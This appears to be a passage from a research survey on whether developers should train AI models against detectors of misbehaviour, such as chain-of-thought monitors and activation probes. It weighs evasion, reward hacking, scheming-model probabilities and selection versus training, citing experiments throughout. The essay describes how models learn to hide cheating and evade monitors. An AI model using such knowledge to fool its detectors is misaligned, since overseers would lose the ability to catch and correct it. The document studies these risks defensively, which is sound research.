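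Nanda replied that outsiders could easily run the experiments that would reveal concealment. He thinks critics must also show either that the training failed to fix the behaviour or that the tool it broke had been useful. In his view, researchers have shown this for the chain of thought, which is easy to read, but not yet for most tools that read a model's internal state.

### The argument as four premises

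The argument against training on a detector needs four claims:

1. The detector is imperfect, so some policies misbehave without drawing many flags.
2. Some of these evading policies are close to the current one.
3. Training can find them, and will settle on one of them instead of an honest policy.
4. Afterwards, the detector can no longer report the failure.

Almost any detector in use can safely be assumed to be imperfect, though this is an empirical claim. Yudkowsky argues that a model might behave well in order to fool its overseers, and that nobody understands the numbers inside a large model well enough to rule this out. A detector is perfect when it measures exactly what developers care about, as Ofria's final filter did when it tracked replication itself. A detector would also be perfect if interpretability became so good that no bad thought went undetected, which Byrnes calls a long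 shot.

Whether an evading policy is close to the current one is also an empirical question, and the answer depends on the model and the task. Training may be unable to reach an evading policy if evasion takes a skill the model lacks. A varied set of detectors might also put evasion out of reach. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that policies that evade all of the detectors at once might exist but be very hard for training to find.

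The dispute is mostly about whether a model will learn to evade the detector before it learns to be honest. OpenAI found in 2025 that a model penalised for openly stated cheating can keep cheating without stating it. This result shows that evasion can happen, but not how often. Nanda points out that training generally leads to whichever behaviour is easiest to learn. The detector has to be very robust if the model can do well at its task only by defeating it, but if the model can also do well honestly, evasion only has to be harder to learn than honesty.

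Developers can make evasion less likely by keeping a policy close to its starting point, but Byrnes sees a problem with this over long periods of training. In a comment that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes, he considers a model that keeps learning new skills while a fixed judge scores its conduct. Strong optimisation would probably teach the model to fool the judge. Weak optimisation, such as a KL penalty produces, would mostly avoid this, but might be unable to correct the model after its other training had changed it a great deal. The essay is more optimistic, and suggests that regular alignment training could keep such a model from drifting too far.

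Byrnes also describes a design in which training would be less likely to create evasion. He thinks the human brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. Someone who believes that a distant friend is suffering feels bad, so the brain's reward system must in some sense read that belief. The resulting reward changes what the person wants but does not directly change the belief, which the brain corrects using what the person perceives. The reward therefore puts no direct pressure on the belief to become unreadable. Current language models have no such separation, so a reward can change the same weights that produce the activations a probe reads.

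In a correction to his essay, Byrnes conceded that this separation solves only part of the problem. Suppose the system already has one deceptive plan that sets off the detector and another that does not. If it happens to try the second and earns a reward, it will use that plan more often. So the design stops training from directly constructing a new evasive plan, but training can still select an existing one.

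The claim that the detector can no longer report the failure is partly a matter of definition. A policy that evades a detector gets a low score from it, or it would not be evading. There is also a logical point that holds even when training has worked. By Bayes' rule, a low score multiplies the odds that a policy is honest by

P(low score | honest) / P(low score | misbehaving)

Before training on the detector, a misbehaving policy rarely gets a low score, so a low score is strong evidence that a policy behaves well. Training rewards low scores, so any policy that has trained successfully on the detector is likely to get one, and well-behaved and misbehaving policies become about equally likely to do so. A low score then gives the developers almost no reason to be more confident in the policy than they already were from their trust in the training method.

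Researchers need to test whether developers who train against a detector lose every other warning as well. A comment on Nanda's essay separates three possible results of training against a probe. The model may really improve, it may change its internal representations so that the old probe fails but a newly trained one works, or it may change them so that new probes fail too. Only the third result leaves developers without a usable probe, and even then other tools might work. Nanda guesses that a new probe will usually work if the old one stayed fixed throughout training. He is more worried about developers who retrain the probe every hundred steps or so, because that could teach the model to avoid any representation that a probe can easily read. He presents these as intuitions that still need testing. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, where the adversary kept learning, a new classifier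 recovered only part of the original signal.

### When a hidden fault is worse than a visible one

Developers who can see a fault can hold the model back while they look for the cause. If training has hidden the fault, they may release the model and discover the fault only after it does damage. They may also conclude that the training method worked and use it on the next model.

How much this matters depends on the costs. Suppose dealing with a visible fault costs c, releasing a model with a hidden fault costs H, and training on the detector makes the model honest with probability q and otherwise hides the fault. Training on the detector then has an expected cost of (1 − q)H, compared with c for leaving the fault visible. It is the better choice only if

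q > 1 − c/H

To be worthwhile, the training has to work more than half the time if a hidden fault does twice as much harm as a visible one, and more than 95% of the time if it does twenty times as much. A held-out detector that catches four in five hidden faults lowers that 95% to about 79%, assuming each fault it catches does only as much harm as a visible one. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why Schoen so strongly emphasizes what developers keep out of training.

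They also help explain why people who agree about the incentive can disagree about what to do. A coding assistant that secretly writes special cases for its tests will waste its users' time and may break their software. Yudkowsky is thinking of a system that could kill everyone, where H is so large that almost no realistic success rate would be high enough.

The comparison assumes that developers act on what they see. If a company would release the model despite a visible fault, keeping the fault visible is much less useful, since users are harmed either way. A visible fault can still help outsiders who can inspect the model, and it gives employees evidence for delaying the release.

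### Correcting a fault without the penalty

Developers who refuse to train on a detector give up the most direct way to remove a fault they know about. Yudkowsky accepts that detection alone would not be enough, because researchers who could see that a moderately capable system was planning to kill people still would not know how to build a more capable one that wasn't. He adds that another company might build the dangerous one anyway.

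*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists other ways to respond to a flag. Developers can repair the environment that allowed the cheating, for instance by preventing submitted code from redefining the function that runs the tests. They can have a language model describe the misbehaviour in general terms, derive a principle from the description, and train the model to follow it. If they catch a model scheming against them, the essay generally advises against deploying it.

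Some of these responses still select for models that evade the detector. If developers repeatedly repair the environment and retrain until the flags stop, they may end up with a model whose faults the detector misses. This selection is much weaker than in reinforcement learning because it acts on a few training runs instead of many thousands of answers.

Wentworth hopes researchers can avoid training against detectors by understanding a model's internal concepts well enough to write the intended goal directly into it. Nobody yet knows how to do this, and by 2025 Wentworth himself put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* expresses doubt that the approach is tractable, and adds that a model that keeps learning after deployment might overwrite the goal anyway.

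Repairing the environment works best for faults with a definite cause. A developer can close the loophole in the LeetCode tests with a few lines of code. But a model that misleads people in conversation may simply be exploiting its judges' inability to check what it tells them, which a developer can't fix with a similar code change.

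## The case for training on some detectors

Developers have no loophole to close when the weakness lies in what human judges can check, so some researchers want to use detectors for such faults in training, despite the risk of evasion. Neel Nanda defended research on this kind of training in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He was responding to criticism of Goodfire, an interpretability company that wants to steer models during training instead of repeatedly training, testing and adjusting them. Nanda doesn't know whether this would do more good than harm, and thinks researchers should find out. He does not claim that companies should already do it with their best models.

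### Every training signal is a proxy

Nanda starts from the premise that all training relies on imperfect proxies. By convention, developers train on outputs, avoid training on the chain of thought, and hardly consider training on internal states, but he sees no principled reason for the difference. He thinks whether a signal survives being trained on is an empirical question, and that first impressions can mislead. For example, final answers and chains of thought both look like ordinary model output, but training on them turned out to have quite different effects.

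He also thinks some goals are easier to specify from a model's internal state. Suppose two policies give the same honest answer, one because the answer is true and the other because it has recognised that it is being tested. A detector that uses only outputs gives both the same score, so no value of λ can favour the first. A probe for whether the model represents the situation as a test might distinguish them.

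*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that screens job applications. The model may represent an applicant's gender but should not base its decision on it, and nobody can check this by reading the decision. The paper's method penalises a model if its output changes when the unwanted concept varies, but lets the model keep representing the concept. In language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the method reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, and a newly fitted linear probe could still detect the concept.

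Nanda does not trust any existing lie detector, so he is less worried than his critics about losing interpretability as a test. He thinks the risk depends on the purpose. Using a model's internal state to train it to write less cluttered code, or to adapt to a user's culture, seems harmless to him. Training away reward hacking this way worries him more, because it might make deception in general harder to detect.

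None of this settles which proxies developers can give up as checks by training on them. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 essay from the research group Aether, adopts a rule it credits to the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Under this rule, developers may train on any proxy, as long as they keep other measures for checking the result and those measures aren't correlated with the ones they train on.

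*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is more favorable to using detectors in training. Its author thinks today's models mostly behave well, apart from faults such as reward hacking and overselling incomplete work, and that training on imperfect judges contributed to this good behavior. Apparent good behavior is weaker evidence against hidden faults than against visible ones, because people can't count faults they haven't noticed.

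The essay recommends training on several strong detectors of different kinds and keeping several more out of training. The training detectors should be chosen so that if the model evades one in a simple way, another easily catches it. Detectors could read activations, reasoning or outputs, and some could stay fixed while others change with the policy. The author thinks developers might even train on all of them if they were varied enough. A commenter objected that without a held-out detector nobody could know whether such training had produced good behaviour or evasion, and that developers should give one up only in an emergency. The author agreed that held-out detectors are desirable, but would accept checks that resemble the training detectors if this let developers remove much more bad behaviour.

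### How much of the behaviour the detector sees

In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, the detector monitored the policy's reasoning but not its tool calls or code edits, so the policy had to hide its intention only in its reasoning. The essay cites a comment by Josh Levy, who suggested that monitoring the actions as well might have made solving the problem honestly easier than hiding the cheating in both places.

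In the terms of the combined reward, honest work earns more than evasion when

λ(p_e − p_h) > r_e − r_h

where r_e and r_h are the average task rewards for evasion and honest work, and p_e and p_h are the shares that the detector flags. Wider coverage can help on both sides. It raises p_e, because cheating now shows in more places. It can also lower r_e, because a policy that must disguise its code as a real solution may pass fewer tests. The figures below are illustrative and extend the earlier example, with λ = 1.

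| Strategy | Average task reward | Flagged if detector sees only reasoning | Expected reward | Flagged if detector sees everything | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.60 | 2% | 0.58 | 2% | 0.58 |
| Cheating with clean reasoning | 0.95 | 10% | 0.85 | 70% | 0.25 |
| Cheating with clean reasoning and disguised code | 0.65 | 10% | 0.55 | 15% | 0.50 |

Honest work scores higher than reward hacking only when λ is above 4.4 with the narrow detector, or above 0.5 with the wider one.

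Most of this benefit depends on disguised code passing less often than open cheating. If both passed at a rate of 0.95, disguised code would earn 0.80 at λ = 1, and honest work would earn more only above a λ of about 2.7. The benefit also shrinks on hard problems. If the policy can solve only 10% of them honestly, λ must exceed 4.2 for honest work to earn more than disguised code, even with the table's lower pass rate for disguised code, and honest work then earns hardly more than submitting nothing.

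Levy was guessing about an experiment that OpenAI had not run in that form. The essay cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to get past either of two monitors, but did not learn to use its reasoning to get past both together. In experiments with lie detectors, models also became honest more often when the detector was more accurate.

### Byrnes's condition

Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* defends such training only for a brain-like design, in which rewards change desires but not beliefs. In his simplified picture, a desire works like a linear probe on beliefs. If a list of numbers b represents a plan, the system scores the plan as w·b. A penalty for deception changes the weights w but does not directly change b.

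One commenter suggested building this with gradient routing, which limits which parameters a training signal can change. They did not know whether a network has separate parameters for beliefs and desires, or whether developers could create them without making the model worse. Another commenter wondered whether the brain's arrangement works simply because accurate beliefs about other people's feelings are useful for so much else. Byrnes answered that usefulness keeps a belief accurate but does not keep it readable. The system could still know that a friend is suffering after the part that reads this belief has stopped detecting it.

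Byrnes also doubts that a fixed judge of behaviour can keep correcting a model that goes on learning. An alternative is to let the model judge itself, with a description of good character in its instructions. Byrnes thinks this works today because models learned from human writing, in which people who promise to be honest usually are. If people always lied after such a promise, the same method would produce a liar. The further later training takes a model from human writing, the less reason there is to trust its self-judgement. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes using both kinds of judge, along with other signals.

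### Frozen and retrained probes

Developers face a similar choice with probes. A linear probe computes a score w·h + b from the model's activations h and flags the answer if the score is positive. If the probe is frozen, w and b stay the same throughout training, so the policy can evade the probe by moving its activations across the boundary. The activations may still encode the information in another direction, which is why Nanda expects that someone could fit a new probe afterwards.

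If developers refit the probe every hundred steps, this escape works only until the next refit, when the new probe finds whatever trace remains. To keep a low score for the whole run, the policy must either give up the behaviour or represent it in a way that no probe of that kind can read. Nanda worries about refitting the probe, but thinks it would probably be the more effective method.

A commenter asked why a second round should be more dangerous than the first, since a policy that has only ever moved its representation to another linear direction might keep doing so. Nanda answered that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable".

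Libon and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. They took two small language models that comply with harmful requests and trained them to lower a probe's harmfulness score, with a KL penalty to preserve their other abilities. With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the harmfulness score from a separate judge, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 in every case. When they updated the probes after each step, harmfulness fell substantially. They also trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model against updated dishonesty probes, and its score on a test of honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

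This supports Nanda's guess about effectiveness, but not his fear about readability. Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to the trained models and measured how often the probes ranked a bad example above a good one. For harmfulness, the rate was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99.

These scores are limited evidence for two reasons. The new probes classified answers from standard datasets, so the scores show that the models still represent harmfulness, but they don't show whether a probe would catch any misbehaviour the models still produce. The training also didn't reward misbehaviour, whereas in the coding example cheating earns more reward than honest work. And although the models became less harmful, they rarely refused harmful requests. Often they produced garbled text or treated the request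 as something innocent. For example, one answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas.

The way the score enters training may matter as much as whether the probe stays fixed. Fel and colleagues split the effect of a penalty into two parts. In simplified form, if D(y) is the probe's score for answer y and π(y) is the policy's probability of giving it, the gradient of the average score is

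E[D(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇D(y)]

The first term makes answers with high detector scores less likely. The second changes the activations behind an answer so that the same words get a lower score, which is the most direct route to evasion. Libon and colleagues included this term in training. The second term disappears if developers use the score only as a number in the reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

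When Fel and colleagues penalised reward hacking and let the gradient pass through the probe's score, the hacking stopped, but the original probe became much less accurate. Without that gradient, the original probes stayed largely reliable in the runs they evaluated. Newly fitted linear probes recovered the concept in most settings either way. These results go against a guess by a commenter on Nanda's essay that reinforcement learning would be worse, because the policy would learn a form of evasion that works on many probes instead of one.

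Developers can also run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the policy's answers. The policy's own activations then don't affect the score, so the policy can lower the penalty only by changing what it writes. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) used this design to reduce hallucinations in a 12-billion-parameter model. The model hallucinated 58% less, but only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the policy making fewer errors. The rest came from corrections that other probes prompted while it was answering.

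In the harmfulness setting that Libon and colleagues had studied, Fel and colleagues found that a fixed probe on a frozen copy reduced harmfulness more than continuously updated probes did, at the same level of usefulness. It also left the trained model easier to monitor. Developers may not have to choose between reducing harmfulness effectively and keeping the model easy to monitor. The frozen copy still receives only text, so the method offers no protection against misleading text. Fel and colleagues' paper and *Features as Rewards* both come from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the method.

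A frozen probe can also fail when the model wasn't trained against it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as a model trained on an ordinary coding reward, while the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that fine-tuning often made frozen probes unreliable, and that a lightweight realignment without new labels repaired every case that needed it. A probe's failure after training with a penalty is therefore not enough to show that the penalty taught evasion, and researchers also need to compare the result with a run that had no penalty.

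### Shared blind spots and commercial pressure

Using several detectors helps less if they miss the same cases. Two detectors that each miss 10% of cheats would together miss 1% if their errors were unrelated, but 10% if they missed the same ones. Training then favours the cheats that both miss, so even the 1% can grow. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* adds that detectors that start with different blind spots may still deteriorate together when developers train against one of them. Researchers have only begun to measure how closely detectors' failures are related.

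Adding detectors also adds false positives. If five detectors each flag 2% of honest answers and their errors are unrelated, together they flag almost 10%. In the earlier example, abandoning the task would then get more reward than honest work once λ exceeded about 6, instead of 30.

Nanda expects different tools to fail separately. If linear probes break, nonlinear ones may still work, and if those break, researchers could try activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The Aether essay makes a similar case for training on probes before training on chains of thought. Developers can hold out probes fitted to other data or other layers, whereas detectors of written reasoning all read the same text, so they all fail if the model stops writing its plans down.

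Critics such as Bronson Schoen answer that companies will not be so careful if a technique helps their products. Nanda thinks that leading companies are unlikely to train their best models on the models' internal states soon, unless the gains are large, because changing their training software would take so much work. A commenter who disagreed estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days at most. Someone in the discussion also pointed out that the reward models used to train chatbots already resemble probes, since many compute their score as a linear function of a language model's final activations.

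Accidents add to the risk. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed chains of thought to the training signal for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already affected a smaller part of Opus 4.6's training.

### Evidence that would move each side

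Critics worry most about a policy under strong pressure to cheat, so the most persuasive experiment would use tasks where cheating earns high reward and honest solutions are rare. Researchers would train one policy with a detector and another without, then independently determine which answers were cheats. If the first policy cheated much less, and other kinds of detectors caught its remaining cheats as often as they caught the second policy's, critics would have less reason to fear that training on one detector would make all of them fail at once.

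Defenders of training on some detectors would have to reconsider if the model kept cheating and newly fitted probes, both linear and nonlinear, lost more accuracy than in the run without a penalty. Nanda's open questions include whether training against a probe breaks activation oracles, and how much harder a probe is to defeat when the policy gets no gradient through it. Fel and colleagues have begun to answer the second question.

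Such results would do more to settle the argument about coding assistants than the one about the far more capable systems that worry Yudkowsky. Success with models of 32 billion parameters or fewer gives little reason for confidence about those systems.

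## The case for using detectors to choose models, not to train them

Developers could avoid part of this dispute by keeping detectors out of training and using them afterwards, to decide which finished models to keep. Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, argued for this in 2025. He proposed that developers who find a model misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from the ones they intended, throw it away and train another one differently. He was answering the view that they can only halt AI development, which he considers implausible, or train against the detector, which he considers doomed to fail.

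### Training on a test, or saving it for the end

MacDermott imagines developers who have a list of ideas for training an aligned model. An idea picked at random produces an aligned model only 10% of the time. The developers also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to evade, because for any misaligned model that fails, there is another misaligned model with almost the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that passes.

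Suppose half of all models that pass the test are aligned. If developers add a penalty for failing it and their trained model passes, MacDermott thinks the chance that the model is aligned is closer to 10%. A slight change in the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass, so he expects the penalty to make misalignment undetectable and change little else. He presents this as a judgement, because nobody can be sure how a penalty alters the course of training.

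Now suppose they leave the test out of training and run it once at the end. If the model fails, they discard it, pick another idea at random and start again. The first model to pass is aligned with probability

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 50%

Given the assumptions, this figure follows from Bayes' rule, because the developers are drawing at random from the models that pass. Only 18% of models pass, so they would have to train between five and six on average to get one that passes.

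MacDermott adds an analogy in which Alice and Bob each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker. Both test people by asking them to translate "I want a million pounds" into French. Alice stops strangers on a street corner until one can translate it, and that person does speak French. Bob puts up a poster offering the money to the first person who can say the phrase in French. The first passer-by doesn't speak French, asks ChatGPT for the translation, and collects the money. Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else on the street.

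The advantage shrinks if the ideas and the test are worse. If only 1% of ideas work, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, the first model to pass has about a 2% chance of being aligned. MacDermott concedes this, but notes that a few decent detectors with independent errors could be as good as one excellent detector. Developers would need seven independent detectors this weak to push the chance above 50%. If aligned models passed each detector 90% of the time, developers would have to train about 118 models on average to find one that passed all seven.

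A commenter pointed out that the ideas may not be independent. Alignment might be easy, so that many of them work, or hard, so that almost none do. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt then has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, and if the third is the first to pass, it is about 1%. Each failure makes it more likely that no idea works, in which case any model that passes is a misaligned one that the test failed to catch. MacDermott replied that his method matters only if some ideas work and others don't. He doubts that all of them would work even if alignment is easy, so he thinks testing would still help.

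### When training on the test could do better

A reply on the Alignment Forum disputes MacDermott's general lesson. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is aligned depend on how informative the test is and how often the training method produces aligned models. Training on the test can change both, but MacDermott assumes that it only makes the test uninformative. In his example, 10% of models are aligned, which is odds of 1 to 9. Passing a test that wasn't used in training multiplies those odds by 9, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If training on the test made it uninformative but raised the share of aligned models to 60%, the developers would be better off training on it.

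According to the reply, a model's values may become hard to change once they have formed, and a model early in training may be unable to fake a test that it could easily fake later, just as some tests of good values work on children but not on adults. Training on the test early could therefore give a model good values that it would keep after it became able to fake the test.

The reply also argues that closeness in weights does not determine what training will do, because the rest of the training objective matters too. Suppose passing the test earns one unit of reward. That unit makes little difference if the other objectives already give misaligned models that fail the test ten units more, or ten units less, than misaligned models that pass. The extra unit is most dangerous when the other objectives reward the two almost equally, because it can then shift training from misaligned models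 that fail to ones that pass. In the coding example, honest work and cheating earn different task rewards, but two cheats that differ only in the sign may earn almost the same.

If a training run costs $10 billion, a company might accept discarding a few models but not a hundred. A company that can afford only one run should care mainly about the chance that its first model is aligned. If a company has a good test and can afford extra runs, the reply recommends finding out which training ideas are bad and dropping them, rather than drawing models at random until one passes.

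None of this shows that training on a test raises the share of aligned models, but *Does training against misalignment remove it?* (Clymer, 2025) gives a reason to think it might. Clymer hypothesizes that "propensities flip faster than capabilities". A few examples may be enough to change what a model tends to do, whereas becoming robustly sneakier may require new skills, which usually take many training steps to learn. If so, the nearest model that passes the test may often be aligned, contrary to MacDermott's assumption.

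Clymer proposed an experiment to check this. Researchers would train a model that often misbehaves in deployment but rarely in testing to behave well in the test cases where they caught it, then measure whether it misbehaved less in deployment. He notes that an earlier study offers some evidence against his hypothesis, because training against easily caught specification gaming did not fully prevent kinds that were harder to catch. But he finds it hard to draw a conclusion from that study, since its models still earned reward for the harder kinds. A coding model that cheats unnoticed also earns its task reward, so his hypothesis is less reassuring for such a model than for one that gains nothing by misbehaving.

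### A condition for training against a detector

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* reduces the choice to a condition on one number. A model is scheming if it pursues aims that its developers would reject and hides them. The essay divides the models that training might produce into three kinds, with probabilities that sum to 1:

- a is the probability of an aligned model.
- w is the probability of a weak schemer, which the detector catches at least some of the time.
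- s is the probability of a strong schemer, which evades the detector.

If training against the detector rules out weak schemers and has no other effect, the probability of a strong schemer rises from s to s/(a + s). In the essay's example, w = 0.6, a = 0.3 and s = 0.1, so the chance of a strong schemer rises from 10% to 25% and the chance of an aligned model rises from 30% to 75%. If only strong schemers can do catastrophic harm, because developers catch the weak ones in time, the training makes a catastrophe more likely.

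Training might also favour aligned models over strong schemers. To measure this, the essay defines Q as the probability of an aligned model divided by the probability of a strong schemer, and the generalisation coefficient R as

R = Q after training against the detector / Q without it

After training, Q equals Ra/s. No weak schemers remain, so the probability of a strong schemer is s/(s + Ra). This is no higher than the original s only if s + Ra is at least 1. Since a + w + s = 1, the condition is

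R ≥ 1 + w/a

With the example's numbers, R must be at least 3, which is exactly its value if every weak schemer becomes aligned and the strong schemers stay as they were. So if training turns any weak schemers into strong ones, it must also turn at least as many strong schemers into aligned models, even though the detector does not flag strong schemers.

The condition also implies that the more often developers detect scheming across different versions of a model, the more cautious they should be about training against it. Although one might expect more examples of bad behaviour to make training more effective, a large w means there are many weak schemers for training to change, and some may become strong schemers.

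One commenter noted that if training attempts are independent, developers could remove weak schemers without any other effect by restarting training whenever the detector finds scheming. This is MacDermott's procedure, so it also raises the chance of a strong schemer, to 25% in this example. It leaves Q unchanged, so its R is 1. Training against the detector therefore produces a better final model than retrying whenever its R is above 1, a much easier threshold to meet than 3. With MacDermott's numbers (a = 0.10, w = 0.81 and s = 0.09), R is only 0.1 if training converts all the weak schemers into strong ones, as he fears.

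Nobody can yet measure R reliably. The essay suggests training against some detectors and checking the result with others whose failures seem unrelated, but notes that the answer might not hold in untested situations. One commenter doubted that enough unrelated detectors exist. He also expected companies to claim success whether or not the training worked, because failure is hard to prove once training has made the most obvious way to measure it useless. Another commenter thought it reasonable to train on flagged examples of frequent but minor faults, such as deliberate underperformance, because developers learn little from seeing the same failure again.

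The condition treats a strong schemer as the only outcome to avoid. The essay notes that a weak schemer could also be catastrophic if developers must soon hand over important work to the model. Those developers might accept a higher chance of a strong schemer in exchange for a higher chance of an aligned model.

### How repeated selection becomes optimisation

MacDermott's 50% figure holds only if every attempt is a fresh random draw. In practice, developers try variations on ideas that scored well, and they usually want the highest score they can get, not just a pass. MacDermott acknowledges this, but says that machine-learning researchers overfit much less to scores they use for choosing between models than to scores they train on. A commenter compared choosing between models to an evolutionary algorithm, which optimises more slowly than gradient descent but can still exploit a flawed measure.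 For example, selection alone was enough for Ofria's digital organisms to evade his filter.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) prove how picking the highest-scoring of k samples affects misalignment. Let η(s) be the probability that a sample with score s is misaligned. If η never falls as the score rises, the top sample is at least as likely to be misaligned as one picked at random, and that likelihood can only stay level or grow as k increases. If η never rises with the score, the top sample is no more likely to be misaligned than a random one, and the likelihood can only stay level or fall as k increases. They prove this for several answers from one model, but the mathematics is the same for choosing among several models.

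A detector's scores may be informative over most of their range, but the highest scores may be misleading. Honest models sometimes set off a detector by accident, so a perfect score might be more common among models that evade it.

| Score on the detector's test | Share of trained models | Chance of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 95% |
| High | 19% | 40% |
| Perfect | 1% | 90% |

A model picked at random has an 85% chance of being misaligned. If developers train ten models and keep the one with the best score, the chance that it is misaligned falls to 51%. If they train a hundred, it rises to 72%, because there is a 63% chance that at least one of them has a perfect score. Developers who keep the first model with a high or perfect score have a 42.5% chance of keeping a misaligned one, however many they have to train. In this example, a fixed pass mark is therefore safer than choosing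 the highest score, although both use the same detector.

Africa and Mani tested seven training methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself, using 108 models they had deliberately given faults. The methods usually reduced reward hacking and increased sycophancy. These changes seemed to come mostly from training the models on text they had written themselves, and less from how the methods selected that text.

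In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated selection over many generations of models. Each model held a set of beliefs, and each belief had one score for how good it looked on an alignment test and another for how much good it really did. Models with better test results contributed more to the next generation. In one version, beliefs came from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. The deceptive beliefs were harmful but looked as good on the test as the benign ones. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up about 32% of the final population.

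This result depends heavily on the assumptions, since a test that cannot distinguish benign from deceptive beliefs cannot select against the deceptive ones. In a simpler version of the simulation with a single cluster, the final share of deceptive beliefs fell from 35% to zero as the correlation between test results and real value rose from 0 to 1. In the most elaborate version, deception fell significantly without a loss in test performance only when the simulation combined mutation with tests that changed over time and became better at identifying real value.

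A large experiment with real models is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each fault, the agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. They never saw the test questions, and a further benchmark was hidden from them entirely. For all ten faults, the method that ranked first on the visible benchmarks also raised the model's score on the hidden one. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

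Chen and colleagues also had to guard against bias from their own selection. For some further tests, they chose whichever of the leading methods did best on the hidden benchmark. The benchmark was then no longer an independent check, so they used simulated conversations that had played no part in selecting anything. They also warn that a top score out of roughly 150 methods is biased upwards, because it partly reflects luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by independent, normally distributed errors, the top scorer would appear about 2.6 standard deviations better than it was.

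### Whether an unused detector stays valid

Using a detector to choose between models works only if it can still detect misbehaviour in those models. Keeping the detector out of training is meant to ensure this, but developers will probably train on some signals and hold back others, and a policy that learns to evade one detector might also evade the rest. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* describes one form of this, "feedback spillover", in which a penalty on a model's output also affects its reasoning.

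In July 2026, researchers at Aether tested whether such spillover is more general. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on programming problems where it could pass the visible test by writing the expected result into its code. Honest versions of the model solved at most about 60% of the problems, so cheating could earn a higher task reward. In each run with a penalty, the researchers subtracted one detector's suspicion score, between 0 and 1, from the task reward. They usually weighted this penalty by λ = 1, but sometimes used a smaller or gradually increasing weight to encourage cheating. They then measured how all the detectors had changed.

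The experiment used six detectors. Four were language-model monitors, two using a weaker model (Haiku 3) and two using a stronger one (DeepSeek-chat). For each model, one monitor received only the policy's output and the other also received its chain of thought. The remaining two detectors were linear probes, one for deception in general and one for reward hacking on these problems. The researchers ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so a probe's scores could change only if the policy's text did. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* instead refitted probes to the trained model's own activations.

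#### Evasion without degradation

A cheat's score can fall without the detector becoming worse at telling cheats from honest answers, so Aether measured the two separately. For evasion, they used the average suspicion score of the cheats. For degradation, they used d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = (average score of cheats − average score of honest answers) / standard deviation

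The standard deviation is that of the scores within each group, or the average of the two standard deviations if they differ. When d′ is zero, the detector gives cheats and honest answers the same average score. If the scores follow normal distributions, d′ determines the AUROC, the probability that a random cheat scores higher than a random honest answer.

The next table uses invented figures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a detector that flags every score above 0.65.

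| | Average score, cheats | Average score, honest answers | d′ | Cheats flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.40 | 4 | 93% | 0.6% |
| Evasion only | 0.50 | 0.10 | 4 | 7% | 0% |
| Degradation only | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1 | 93% | 69% |

In the second row, developers who kept the old threshold would miss nearly all the cheats. But the detector still separates the two groups as well as before, so lowering the threshold to 0.35 would restore the original rates. To know that, developers would need some answers from the trained policy that they had labeled by some other method. In the last row, no threshold would restore the original accuracy.

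#### How the detectors affected one another

The stronger monitor was very hard to evade. When trained against it, the policy learned to cheat only if the penalty was very low, and even then the monitor usually rated the policy's behavior as suspicious. Training against the weaker monitor was less successful. When the policy learned to evade one version of that monitor, the other version also rated the policy's behavior as less suspicious, even though the two versions received different text.

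Evasion also spread between different kinds of detector, but less strongly. Training against a language-model monitor slightly lowered the probes' scores for cheats. Training against probes seemed to lower the monitor's scores for cheats less often, though the margins of error were wide.

Degradation followed a different pattern. Most detectors became slightly worse even in runs without a penalty, probably because the policy's answers changed as it cheated more. Aether subtracted this decline from the other results. Training against a weak monitor made the probes worse at separating cheats from honest answers. Training against a probe considerably degraded all four language-model monitors, possibly more than it degraded the other probe. Training against the strong monitor made most of the other detectors better at separating cheats from honest answers. Aether says it could not have predicted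 even the direction of the effects between monitors and probes.

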